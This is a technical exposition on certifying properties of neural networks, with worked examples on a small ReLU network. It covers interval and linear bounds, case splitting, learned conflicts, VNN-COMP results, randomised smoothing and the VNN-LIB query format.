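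Lipschitz constants depend on how we measure distance, which for the example network is the larger of the changes in x1 and x2. The first layer can at most double a change, the second multiplies it by at most 0.7, and the subtraction in y1 = v21 − v22 can double it again, so 2.8 is a valid constant for y1. The smallest valid constant is 1, because the sizes of y1's coefficients on x1 and x2 never sum to more than 1 in any region of the plane. They sum to exactly 1 in the region where y1 equals 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, and in another where it equals 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2. Multiplying layer by layer therefore gives a bound 2.8 times the smallest valid constant for a network with two hidden layers, and the excess can compound in deeper ones.

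### Quantitative equational logic

Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2016), in *Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning*, made this bookkeeping part of the logic. They replace the equation s = t with a statement that carries its own tolerance, s =ε t, which means that the distance between s and t is at most ε. Besides the usual rules for substituting terms and combining derivations, the logic has these:

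```
t =0 t
if s =ε t,                          then t =ε s
if s =ε t and t =δ u,               then s =ε+δ u
if s =ε t and δ > ε,                then s =δ t
if s1 =ε t1, ..., sn =ε tn,         then f(s1, ..., sn) =ε f(t1, ..., tn)
if s =δ t for every δ > ε,          then s =ε t
```

The third rule replaces transitivity. *On the Axiomatizability of Quantitative Algebras* (2018) describes this change in general. Exact equations define a congruence, which sorts terms into groups that every function respects, and pruning needs this structure. Approximate equations define only a distance between terms, so classical results about equations do not carry over directly.

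Much of the theory survives in a new form. In *Quantitative Equational Logic*, Bacci, Mardare and colleagues (2026) prove that the logic is complete: if an approximate equation holds in every model of a set of axioms, the rules can derive it from those axioms. But some derivations are infinite, because the last rule in the list has infinitely many premises. Suppose the axioms put a and b within 2 of each other and let us improve any bound 1 + ε to 1 + ε/2. We get 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, but we can derive 1 only from the whole infinite sequence. According to Bacci and colleagues, Matteo Mio showed in 2025 that this rule is often unnecessary.

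The logic requires a distance on every type of value. Its fifth rule requires every function to be non-expansive, which means that changing each argument by at most ε changes the result by at most ε. The output y1 of the example network satisfies this rule because its Lipschitz constant is 1. The function k(x) = 10x does not. Even ordinary addition fails, because changing both x and y by ε can change x + y by 2ε. Trained networks often violate the rule badly. Cordeiro and colleagues recall the discovery that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the prediction of even the most accurate networks.

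Later work relaxes the requirement. *Beyond Nonexpansive Operations in Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning* (Mio, Sarkis and Vingudelli, 2022) gives each function its own distance between lists of arguments and requires the function to be non-expansive only under that distance. *Metric preservation under approximate algebraic laws* (Pandey, 2026) gives each argument of a function a weight, which is a Lipschitz constant for that argument. Addition has weight 1 for each argument, and k has weight 10. The bound on an error inside a term is multiplied by each weight around it, so an error of 0.01 in g(x) gives a bound of 0.01 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10 for k(k(k(g(x)))). Pandey assumes that no two values are more than 1 apart, so a bound of 10 gives no information.

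Pandey also proves that a small tolerance can be a very strong assumption. The average of two numbers, (x + y)/2, is not associative, since averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives 0.25, while averaging the average of 0 and 0 with 1 gives 0.5. A program that tested associativity only on numbers close together might still accept the law with a tolerance of 0.01. Pandey's theorem is that if an operation returns x when both arguments are x, gives each argument weight 1/2, and is associative within α, then no two values can be more than 4α apart. The program could therefore derive from the accepted law that all numbers lie within 0.04 of each other. A false exact law usually fails its tests quickly, but a law with a false tolerance can pass them and lead the program to other false conclusions.

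Tolerances also don't handle exceptions. Bollig's second network outputs 0.07 on all inputs (−t, −t) with t ≥ 0, so its error there is t + 0.07, which grows without bound. No tolerance can therefore make "the network computes the maximum" true for all inputs. The property needs a precondition, such as a range of allowed inputs, and the logic has no method for finding one.

Theory exploration still needs a way to simplify terms while tracking the error. Bacci and colleagues regard quantitative rewriting as a step towards automated tools for the logic, but research on it is recent. *Graded Quantitative Narrowing* (2025) uses a version of confluence, the property that the order of simplifications does not affect the final result. In the quantitative version, if a term simplifies to s1 with error ε1 and to s2 with error ε2, then s1 and s2 must simplify to a common term with a combined error no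 worse than ε1 and ε2 together. A conjecturing program could use such rules to prune a term only when the accumulated error stays below a limit.

### What passing random tests is worth

False laws about recursive functions usually fail on small inputs, because short lists already exercise every equation in a short definition. For example, rev (xs ++ ys) = rev xs ++ rev ys fails when xs is [1] and ys is [2]. A program with a special case for one large number is an exception, but programmers write few of those.

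In high dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still have almost no volume. Suppose a network takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and fails whenever every pixel is in the lowest 99% of its range. This region makes up 0.99 to the power 784, or about 0.0004, of the input space, so a uniformly random image would land in it about once in 2,600 tries. If the region covers only half of each pixel's range, random sampling will almost certainly never find it.

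If a conjecture has a true failure rate of p, then 1,000 independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability is about 0.05 for p = 0.003 and smaller for larger p, so 1,000 passed tests give a 0.3% bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million passes. It also holds only for the tested distribution, so a network that passes on random pixels may still fail often on photographs.

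A failure rate below 0.3% is ordinary for a trained network. A network with the average accuracy that Gross and colleagues report is wrong on 0.08% of inputs, so 1,000 random tests would find no errors about 45% of the time. In those cases, the conjecture "this network outputs the maximum" would pass every test, although it is false for about 13,000 inputs.

Conjecturing programs also have a statistical problem because they test many statements at once. If a program tests 1,000 false conjectures that each fail on 0.3% of inputs, about 50 will pass, and we can't tell them from true ones by their test results. To be 95% confident about every conjecture that passes out of 1,000, we have to weaken the bound on each one's failure rate from 0.3% to about 1%. This matters less for symbolic functions, because most false conjectures about them fail more often and a prover usually checks the ones that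 pass.

Continuity helps in the search for counterexamples, because the slope of a network's output shows which small change to the input would bring it closer to a violation. Programs over lists have no such slope. Random points refute the false claim that y1 ≤ 0.99 on the square only about once in 23,000 tries. A search that starts at a random point and climbs the slope of y1 in small steps reaches the corner (1, −1), where y1 = 1, from three sevenths of the square. From the other starting points it stalls where y1 is flat, but ten random starts would all stall only about 0.4% of the time. A failed search still does not prove the claim, since every start may have stalled.

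### Where the contrast is weaker

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a deployed network has a finite set of possible inputs. A byte is even a symbolic datatype with 256 constructors, and induction over it means checking 256 cases. One can test a network with two 8-bit inputs on all 65,536 pairs, but this quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. With 784 pixels of 8 bits each, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Finiteness is more useful when it allows other proof methods. Cordeiro and colleagues report that for some binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, one can translate robustness into a purely propositional logic problem and pass it to a standard solver. Networks with integer weights allow similar translations into integer programming.

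Handwritten programs that use floating-point numbers share many of these problems. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A conjecturing program would either reject the associativity of addition or need a tolerance and face the errors described above. Of the four differences in the table, only the one about definitions separates learned functions from handwritten ones. The other three come mostly from working with continuous quantities.

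A designer can also choose an architecture that guarantees a law whatever the weights turn out to be. For order-invariance, apply the same small network g to each input, combine the results with a sum or a maximum, and pass the combined value to a second network h:

```
f([x1, ..., xn]) = h(max(g(x1), ..., g(xn)))
```

Swapping two inputs only swaps two arguments of max, so the output stays the same. The induction used for largest therefore applies to f and covers lists of every length, even though g and h are trained. A sum is also independent of order in exact arithmetic, but a floating-point sum can depend on order because of rounding, which taking a maximum doesn't involve.

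Monotonicity is also easy to build in. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower the value of any neuron, including the output. A house-price model built this way would never lower its estimate when the floor area rises. But a ReLU network without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never falls as an input grows, so the model could not learn that each extra square metre adds less to the price than the last. Designs that combine minima and maxima avoid this restriction. Constraining the weights can also limit the Lipschitz constant. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most 1, a ReLU network is non-expansive and meets the requirement of Mardare and colleagues, but it can no longer react sharply to small changes in its input.

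Laws of this kind are exact, apart from rounding, so a theory exploration program could safely use them to prune. If f ignores the order of its arguments, the program needs to consider only one ordering. However, somebody has to know the law before training, and it may not be the law that matters most. An order-invariant network can still give the wrong maximum for a list, and it will then give the same wrong answer for every ordering of that list.

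## How can a property be proved for every input in a continuous region?

A square in the plane contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier has to calculate with the whole square at once instead of running the network on each input. Most verifiers do this by replacing the exact set of values that the neurons can take with a larger but simpler set, such as a box. If the postcondition holds on the larger set, it holds for every input in the square. If it fails there, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may come from values that no input in the square produces.

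We can compare the main methods on the example network, which assigns the input (1, −1) to class 1. We want to prove local robustness with radius r, meaning that y1 > y2 whenever each input coordinate differs from the corresponding coordinate of (1, −1) by at most r. The claim is true for every r below 1 but fails at r = 1, because the square of allowed inputs then includes the origin, where both outputs are 0.

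### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, we use the lower bound of every term with a positive weight and the upper bound of every term with a negative weight. For the upper bound we do the reverse. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. At radius 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

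```
x1 − x2             is in [1.8, 2.2]        so v11 is in [1.8, 2.2]
x1 + x2             is in [−0.2, 0.2]       so v12 is in [0, 0.2]
0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12   is in [0.86, 1.10]      so v21 is in [0.86, 1.10]
−0.5·v11 + 0.1·v12  is in [−1.10, −0.88]    so v22 = 0
```

Therefore y1 is at least 0.86 and y2 is at most −0.86, so y1 exceeds y2 by at least 1.72, which proves the claim. The smallest actual margin is 1.8, at the corner (0.9, −0.9), so the interval bound is only 0.08 too low. The proof takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

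At radius 0.8, the same steps give a different result:

```
x1 − x2             is in [0.4, 3.6]        so v11 is in [0.4, 3.6]
x1 + x2             is in [−1.6, 1.6]       so v12 is in [0, 1.6]
0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12   is in [−0.12, 1.80]     so v21 is in [0, 1.80]
−0.5·v11 + 0.1·v12  is in [−1.80, −0.04]    so v22 = 0
```

The lower bound before the last ReLU is now −0.12, so v21 might be zero, which would make y1 and y2 equal. The proof therefore fails, even though the claim is true.

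The bound of −0.12 combines v11 = 0.4 with v12 = 1.6, but no input in the square produces both. The value v11 = 0.4 occurs only at (0.2, −0.2), where x1 + x2 is 0 and v12 is therefore 0. The value v12 = 1.6 occurs only at (1.8, −0.2), where v11 is 2. Each interval is exact for its own neuron, but the intervals do not capture the two neurons' dependence on the same inputs. In a deep network, interval calculations can lose information this way at every layer, until the intervals are too wide to prove anything.

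One remedy is to include the interval bounds in the network's training objective, which favours weights that keep the bounds narrow. Another is to use shapes that record how neurons depend on each other. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which describe all neurons in a layer as sums of the same few unknown quantities, so a shared unknown can cancel when one neuron is subtracted from another.

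### Linear bounds

A different way to keep the dependence is to bound each neuron by a linear function of the inputs instead of by two numbers. Weighted sums of linear functions are linear, and so is a ReLU that is known to be on or off. Only an undecided ReLU, whose input z can lie anywhere between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, needs an approximation. Its output v satisfies three linear inequalities:

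```
v ≥ 0
v ≥ z
v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

On a graph of v against z, these lines enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u.

At radius 0.8, the undecided neuron is v12, with l = −1.6 and u = 1.6. The top edge of its triangle gives v12 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.8. Substituting this into the input of v21 gives

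```
0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12 ≥ 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.2·(0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.8)
                  = 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2 − 0.16
```

The last line is smallest when x1 is as low as possible and x2 is as high as possible. At (0.2, −0.2) it equals 0.08 + 0.12 − 0.16 = 0.04. So v21 is at least 0.04, and v22 is still zero. This proves the claim that the intervals could not prove.

CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019) automate this substitution, working backwards through the layers from the quantity to be bounded. At each undecided ReLU, they use the top edge of the triangle if the neuron's coefficient makes its largest value the worst case, as with −0.2·v12 above. Otherwise, they use a single line as a lower bound, v ≥ α·z, where α lies between 0 and 1. When only the network's inputs remain, the worst corner of the box gives the bound.

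Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give a tighter one. DeepPoly chooses 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead tunes the values of α by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. A poor choice of α loosens the bound but leaves it valid, so the proof's soundness does not depend on how well the optimiser works. The calculations are mostly matrix operations, which suit the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training.

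### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds also fail if the square is large enough. At radius 0.9, the calculation above gives a lower bound of −0.08 for the input of v21, although the true minimum is 0.1. The error comes from the triangle, whose top edge allows v12 to be as high as 0.9 at the worst corner, where its actual value is 0.

We can remove this error by considering two cases. Once we know whether v12 is on or off, its output is an exact linear function and we don't need the triangle. At radius 0.8:

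```
v12 off:  v12 = 0,        so 0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12 = 0.5·(x1 − x2)      ≥ 0.2
v12 on:   v12 = x1 + x2,  so 0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12 = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2    ≥ 0.2
```

Each line is a small linear program, a problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers handle linear programs with many thousands of variables. Both minimums here are at the corner (0.2, −0.2), so v21 is at least 0.2 everywhere in the square, and y1 exceeds y2 by at least 0.4, which is the exact minimum. The table compares the three methods' lower bounds for the input of v21. A method proves the claim when its bound is positive.

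| Radius | Intervals | Linear bounds | One split on v12 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.26 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

Intervals prove robustness up to a radius of about 0.71, linear bounds prove it up to about 0.83, and a single split proves it for any radius below 1.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to avoid this growth for every network. Practical verifiers try to settle most cases in large groups.

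Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017 and tested on ACAS Xu, delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear programs. At first it treats the input z and output v of each ReLU as unrelated variables and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including the negated postcondition. If no such values exist, the property holds. Otherwise, some pairs usually violate v = max(0, z), and Reluplex repairs them one at a time, though repairing one pair may break another. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it several times without success. Its successor, Marabou, combines this approach with bound propagation.

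A verifier can also pass the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For each undecided ReLU, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

```
v ≥ 0,   v ≥ z,   v ≤ u·a,   v ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
```

These constraints give v = 0 when a = 0 and v = z when a = 1. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, they describe exactly the triangle. The solver therefore starts with this linear relaxation and fixes the values of a as needed. α,β-CROWN uses this method for smaller networks. It uses its own linear bounds as l and u, because narrower bounds make the triangles smaller.

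For larger networks, the leading tools use branch and bound:

```
start with one case in which no neuron is fixed
while cases remain:
    take a case and compute bounds on all neurons
    if the bounds rule out a violation:    discard the case
    else if a trial input is a violation:  stop and report it
    else:  choose an undecided neuron and add two cases, on and off
if no cases remain, the property holds
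```

The bounds don't have to be exact, because a poor bound only leads to another split. Discarding a case with k fixed neurons settles every combination of states of the remaining neurons. The choice of which neuron to split on also matters. In the example at radius 0.9, splitting on v12 finishes the proof, while splitting on v21 leaves the loose triangle for v12 in place.

Fixing a neuron as on or off also constrains the inputs. On the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the smallest value of 2·x1 + x2 is −3. But if v12 is on, then x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so subtracting x1 + x2 gives the lower bound 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 2·x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2) = x1 ≥ −1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the multipliers on such constraints. Here β is 1, but any β of 0 or more gives a valid bound, so the tool can optimise β together with α. This gives it much of the benefit of a linear program without running a separate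 solver on every case.

When a network has few inputs, splitting the input region can be simpler. If we cut the square of radius 0.8 at x1 = 1, even interval bounds, the weakest method, succeed. They give the input of v21 a lower bound of 0.04 on the left half and 0.28 on the right half. But halving every pixel range of a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

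### Learned conflicts and other small lemmas

A verifier proves many lemmas that the original claim doesn't mention, such as a bound on one neuron ("v12 ≤ 1.6 on this square") or the fact that a particular combination of on and off neurons cannot lead to a violation. Associativity had a similar role in the proof about reversing joined lists. But an induction proof may be impossible without the right lemma, whereas a verifier's lemmas only shorten its proof, because it could in principle check every combination of on and off neurons instead.

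Most verifiers discard the combinations they have ruled out when a query ends, although users often ask a series of similar questions about one network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep these combinations, which they call conflicts. They prove that a conflict remains valid when a later query concerns the same network, all or part of the earlier input region, and all or some of the earlier forbidden outputs.

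Suppose a verifier searches the example network for an input with y1 < y2 in the square of radius 2 around (1, −1). It first tries the case where v11 is on and v12 is off. This case is the precondition x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which is already known to guarantee y1 > y2, so it contains no violation. The verifier records the conflict and continues. In another case it finds the violation (0, 1), which the network assigns to class 2. The network is therefore not robust at radius 2, and the next query uses radius 0.9. There x1 − x2 is at least 0.2, so v11 is always on. Together with the recorded conflict, this means that v12 must be on in any violation, which leaves the verifier one case to examine instead of two.

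This conflict is also a lemma that a person can read. Gopinath and colleagues search for such decision patterns directly, but here the verifier found one while searching for a violation.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. A solver for propositional logic stores the conflicts, checks each new case against them, and infers which other neurons the conflicts force on or off. The program does not store a new conflict if a shorter stored one already covers it, much as QuickSpec drops laws that follow from earlier ones.

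One experiment used binary search to look for the largest radius at which a digit classifier is robust, for each of 1,000 images. The search tries several radii per image, and queries at smaller radii can reuse conflicts from larger ones. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. Each search recorded about 107 conflicts on average, but these ruled out a case or fixed a neuron only about 8 times. A few such deductions can still save a lot of work if they occur early, because each one removes every case beneath it.

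The gain was larger on queries about a controller for docking a spacecraft. When a query timed out, the verifier cut the input region in half and tried each half, reusing the conflicts it had found on the whole region. Reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. These averages cover only the 491 of 680 queries that needed an input split, since the others had no earlier conflicts to reuse.

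A third task was to find a small set of pixels sufficient to determine how a traffic-sign network classifies an image. Reuse reduced the average final set only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search reached small sets sooner. Only 70 of the 1,000 images tried produced conflicts that later queries could use. All three experiments compare Marabou with and without reuse, so they don't show whether a faster verifier such as α,β-CROWN would gain as much.

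Other tools learn within a single query. NeuralSAT takes its search method from logic solvers, which record the reason for each failure and use it to avoid repeating the failure elsewhere. α,β-CROWN turns some of its failed cases into extra linear constraints, called cutting planes, that tighten the bounds in the remaining cases. A newer technique uses the constraints in each case to shrink the input region and the neurons' bounds. In Kaulen and colleagues' paper, α,β-CROWN's developers report that this technique reduced running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

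Conflicts are much narrower than the lemmas that theory exploration produces. They refer to individual neurons in one network, so they lose their meaning if someone retrains that network. The verifier also proves each conflict as it finds it, without a separate stage of conjecturing and testing.

### Results from the verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests these methods on shared problems. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which had a regular track of 16 benchmarks and an extended track of 9. The time limits for all queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

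α,β-CROWN won. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track, or 95%, by either proving the property or finding a violation. Sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters account for 1,080 of those queries, and without them the share is 92%. In the extended track, which has more unusual architectures, it solved 606 of 749 queries, or 81%. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

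| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

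How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool settled every query about VGGNet-16, the largest network, but only five-eighths of those about transformers almost 2,000 times smaller. One reason is that some VGGNet-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, while the transformer queries allow every pixel to change, although only by one brightness level out of 255. The transformer set also excludes queries that a simple linear bound could prove or an attack could refute. Transformers also contain operations such as softmax, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

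A verifier can also score highly because the properties it has to prove are weak. On the MetaRoom benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries about whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. Typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The 95% is a success rate on problems that researchers chose for a competition, so it doesn't measure how often a verifier would succeed on properties that users need.

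Tools also gave wrong answers, and the number depends on how strictly the organisers check a reported violation. Rounding can make the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so Kaulen and colleagues counted errors in two ways. In the strict count, a violation is valid only if it reappears exactly on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant count allows a discrepancy of one millionth.

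| Tool | Regular-track queries solved (strict) | Wrong or unsupported (strict) | Wrong or unsupported (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox, which relies on sampling, made most of the errors. On the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 647 violations and SobolBox found 215. SobolBox marked 795 of the 1,080 properties as true, but only 433 were. Even a directed search can therefore miss most violations in a small network, in this case one with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

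The tolerant count is probably more accurate in some cases. On one benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers, α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 50 queries. NeuralSAT had declared 12 of those properties true and CORA 18, but the strict count recorded none of these as errors. On CIFAR-100, NNV declared 190 of 200 properties true, while α,β-CROWN found violations of 29, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts conflict with a reported violation. NNV still came first on that benchmark under the strict count, but scored zero under the tolerant one.

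For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues applied only the strict check, so a wrong "holds" verdict can still go unpenalized if the known violation depends on rounding.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best-performing tools are converging on linear bounds computed on GPUs within a branch-and-bound search.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for these methods. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. They build a new classifier g from the original network f and prove that g, rather than f, is robust. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every pixel.

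Moving x a short distance changes g only gradually, because the clouds of noisy images around the two points mostly overlap. Suppose f predicts class A on a fraction p of the noisy images around x, where p is more than half. We want to know how far x can move before this fraction might drop to a half. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case a flat boundary separates class A from everything else. The fraction p then fixes the distance from x to the boundary, and g keeps its prediction for every change shorter than

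```
R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. It picks a candidate class from a small first sample, runs f on a fresh sample of noisy images, and calculates a lower confidence bound for p. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy images receive the same class. Then p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, and R is about 0.69. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this radius covers changing every pixel by about 0.025 (six brightness levels out of 255) or changing a single pixel by 0.69. Using 100,000 noisy images, a hundred times as many, raises R only to about 1.00, even if they all receive the same class.

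This guarantee covers every change to x shorter than R, including changes an adversary chooses. The earlier 0.3% bound on a failure rate, which also came from 1,000 passed tests, did not cover adversarial choices. The guarantee applies only to g, so the original network f may still misclassify an image very close to x, or even x itself. To get this protection, one has to deploy g, which means running f many times for each prediction and accepting a small chance that the sample returns the wrong class.

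The method works for any architecture and size because it only requires running f, not inspecting its weights. More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Developers usually train f on noisy images to compensate, but accuracy still tends to fall as σ grows. A given radius also allows a smaller change per pixel in larger images. An ImageNet image of the size that VGGNet-16 accepts has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.00 spread evenly over them changes each by about two-thirds of a brightness level.

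The certificate may also be wrong because the sample was unusually favourable. If a program issued 1,000 certificates at 95% confidence, up to 50 could be false on average. A conclusion that used several certificates as lemmas could fail if any one of them were false. Interval and linear bounds carry no such statistical risk, so a verifier can combine any number of them.

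## Which properties of neural networks can be certified, and where are the limits?

Bounds and case splits can in principle settle any claim "P(x) implies Q(f(x))" about a ReLU network f if P and Q are linear conditions. Some useful properties are claims of this form about a single run of the network. Others compare two runs, compare two networks or concern an average, and they usually take more computation to certify. In the table, x₀ is a fixed input, D is a probability distribution, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′.

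| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, then f assigns x and x₀ the same class |
| Input-output rule | if P(x), then Q(f(x)) |
| Lipschitz bound | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ |
| Monotonicity in input i | if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and the other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Symmetry under s | f(s(x)) = f(x) for all x |
| Agreement of f and g | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for all x in a region |
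| Global robustness | if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, then f assigns x and x′ the same class |
| Average performance | f is correct with probability at least p on inputs drawn from D |

### Properties of a single run

A second common definition of local robustness limits how much the output can change, rather than requiring the class to stay the same. Neither definition implies the other. In the example network, moving the input from (2.4, 1) to (1.4, 1) changes each output by only 0.06, but the class changes from 1 to 2. Moving the input from (1, −1) to (1.8, −1.8) changes each output by 0.8, but the class stays the same. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, warn that training a network for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another.

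In competitions, verifiers now settle most queries about the local robustness of image classifiers with a few million weights. But *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues), a report on a February 2025 seminar, concludes that existing methods still do not scale to the very deep networks in common use. Local robustness also suits images better than text, because every point near an image is another image, while a small region around the vector that encodes a sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

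Input-output rules are easiest to write for controllers such as ACAS Xu, because their inputs are physical measurements with known meanings. The best verifiers settle every ACAS Xu query in the competition. Rules can also group the classes of an image classifier. Flinkow and colleagues describe a constraint on the combined probability of "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". Under this constraint, mistaking a man for a boy is a smaller error than mistaking him for a bicycle.

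### Why comparing two runs costs more

To compare two runs, a verifier usually treats two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network. This doubles the number of neurons and squares the number of on/off combinations, from 16 to 256 in the example network.

Bounds also become looser if the verifier analyses the copies separately. Suppose we round the second-layer weights of the example network to multiples of 1/8 to save memory, which changes −0.2 to −0.25 and 0.1 to 0.125. We want to know how much the rounding can change y1 when x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put y1 between −0.2 and 1 in the original network and between −0.25 and 1 in the rounded one. From these bounds alone, the two values could differ by as much as 1.25.

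We get a much tighter bound by comparing the networks neuron by neuron. Their first layers are identical, so v11 and v12 are the same in both. The inputs to v21 differ by 0.05·v12, which is at most 0.1, and the inputs to v22 differ by 0.025·v12, which is at most 0.05. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the two values of y1 differ by at most 0.15. The largest actual difference is 1/15, or about 0.067.

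Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show how to turn such a comparison into an ordinary question about one network. If the two networks output y and z, we add a final neuron that computes

```
−ReLU(y − z) − ReLU(z − y)
```

This equals 0 when y = z and is negative otherwise, so the networks agree everywhere exactly when the new output is never negative. The same construction handles any combination of linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". The combined network is at most a constant factor larger than the original networks and the formula together, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with that size.

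### Two networks in the standard format

VNN-LIB is the standard language for specifying properties for verifiers. Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input vector X and one output vector Y, so a query cannot refer to two runs. Users worked around this by merging two model files into one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* argues that the merged file is not the one that will be deployed, and that merging prevents the verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

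Cordeiro and colleagues list other problems with version 1.0. A query cannot refer to neurons inside the network or to a data set. Users can only query whether an input with certain features exists, so they have to negate a property by hand before checking it. A one-line definition of local robustness becomes a file of about two thousand lines because the format cannot express "for every pixel".

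Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. The following query asks whether y1 in the example network can fall when x1 rises and x2 stays fixed:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
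```

The answer is yes, since the network gives y1 = 0 at (−1, 1) and y1 = −0.2 at (1, 1). The line `equal-to f` means that both declarations refer to the same model file. For a retrained or rounded network, the user writes `isomorphic-to f` instead, meaning that the networks have the same structure but may have different weights. A verifier can then compare them neuron by neuron, as we did above. Version 2.0 also gives access to hidden neurons, so a query can use a decision pattern such as "v12 is off" as its precondition.

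The format does not allow a query to compare numbers of different types, such as 16-bit and 32-bit values. To compare the outputs of a 32-bit network and a 16-bit version of it, a user has to declare everything as `real`, which allows the verifier to ignore rounding. If the two model files use different versions of ONNX, the usual file format for networks, the verifier should return an error.

Queries also contain no quantifiers. The verifier checks whether some input satisfies all the assertions, so a query cannot directly express a claim such as "for every x there is an x′ with a higher score". Cordeiro and colleagues describe two richer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let users write a property once, attach it to a data set and translate it into verifier queries.

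### Lipschitz bounds and global robustness

A Lipschitz bound is a property of two runs of a network, but we can often prove one without copying the network. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that share the same on/off combination of its units, and a straight line between two inputs passes through finitely many of these regions. If the slope is bounded in every region, the change along the whole line is also bounded. A verifier therefore only has to bound the slope, which it can do by considering one input at a time.

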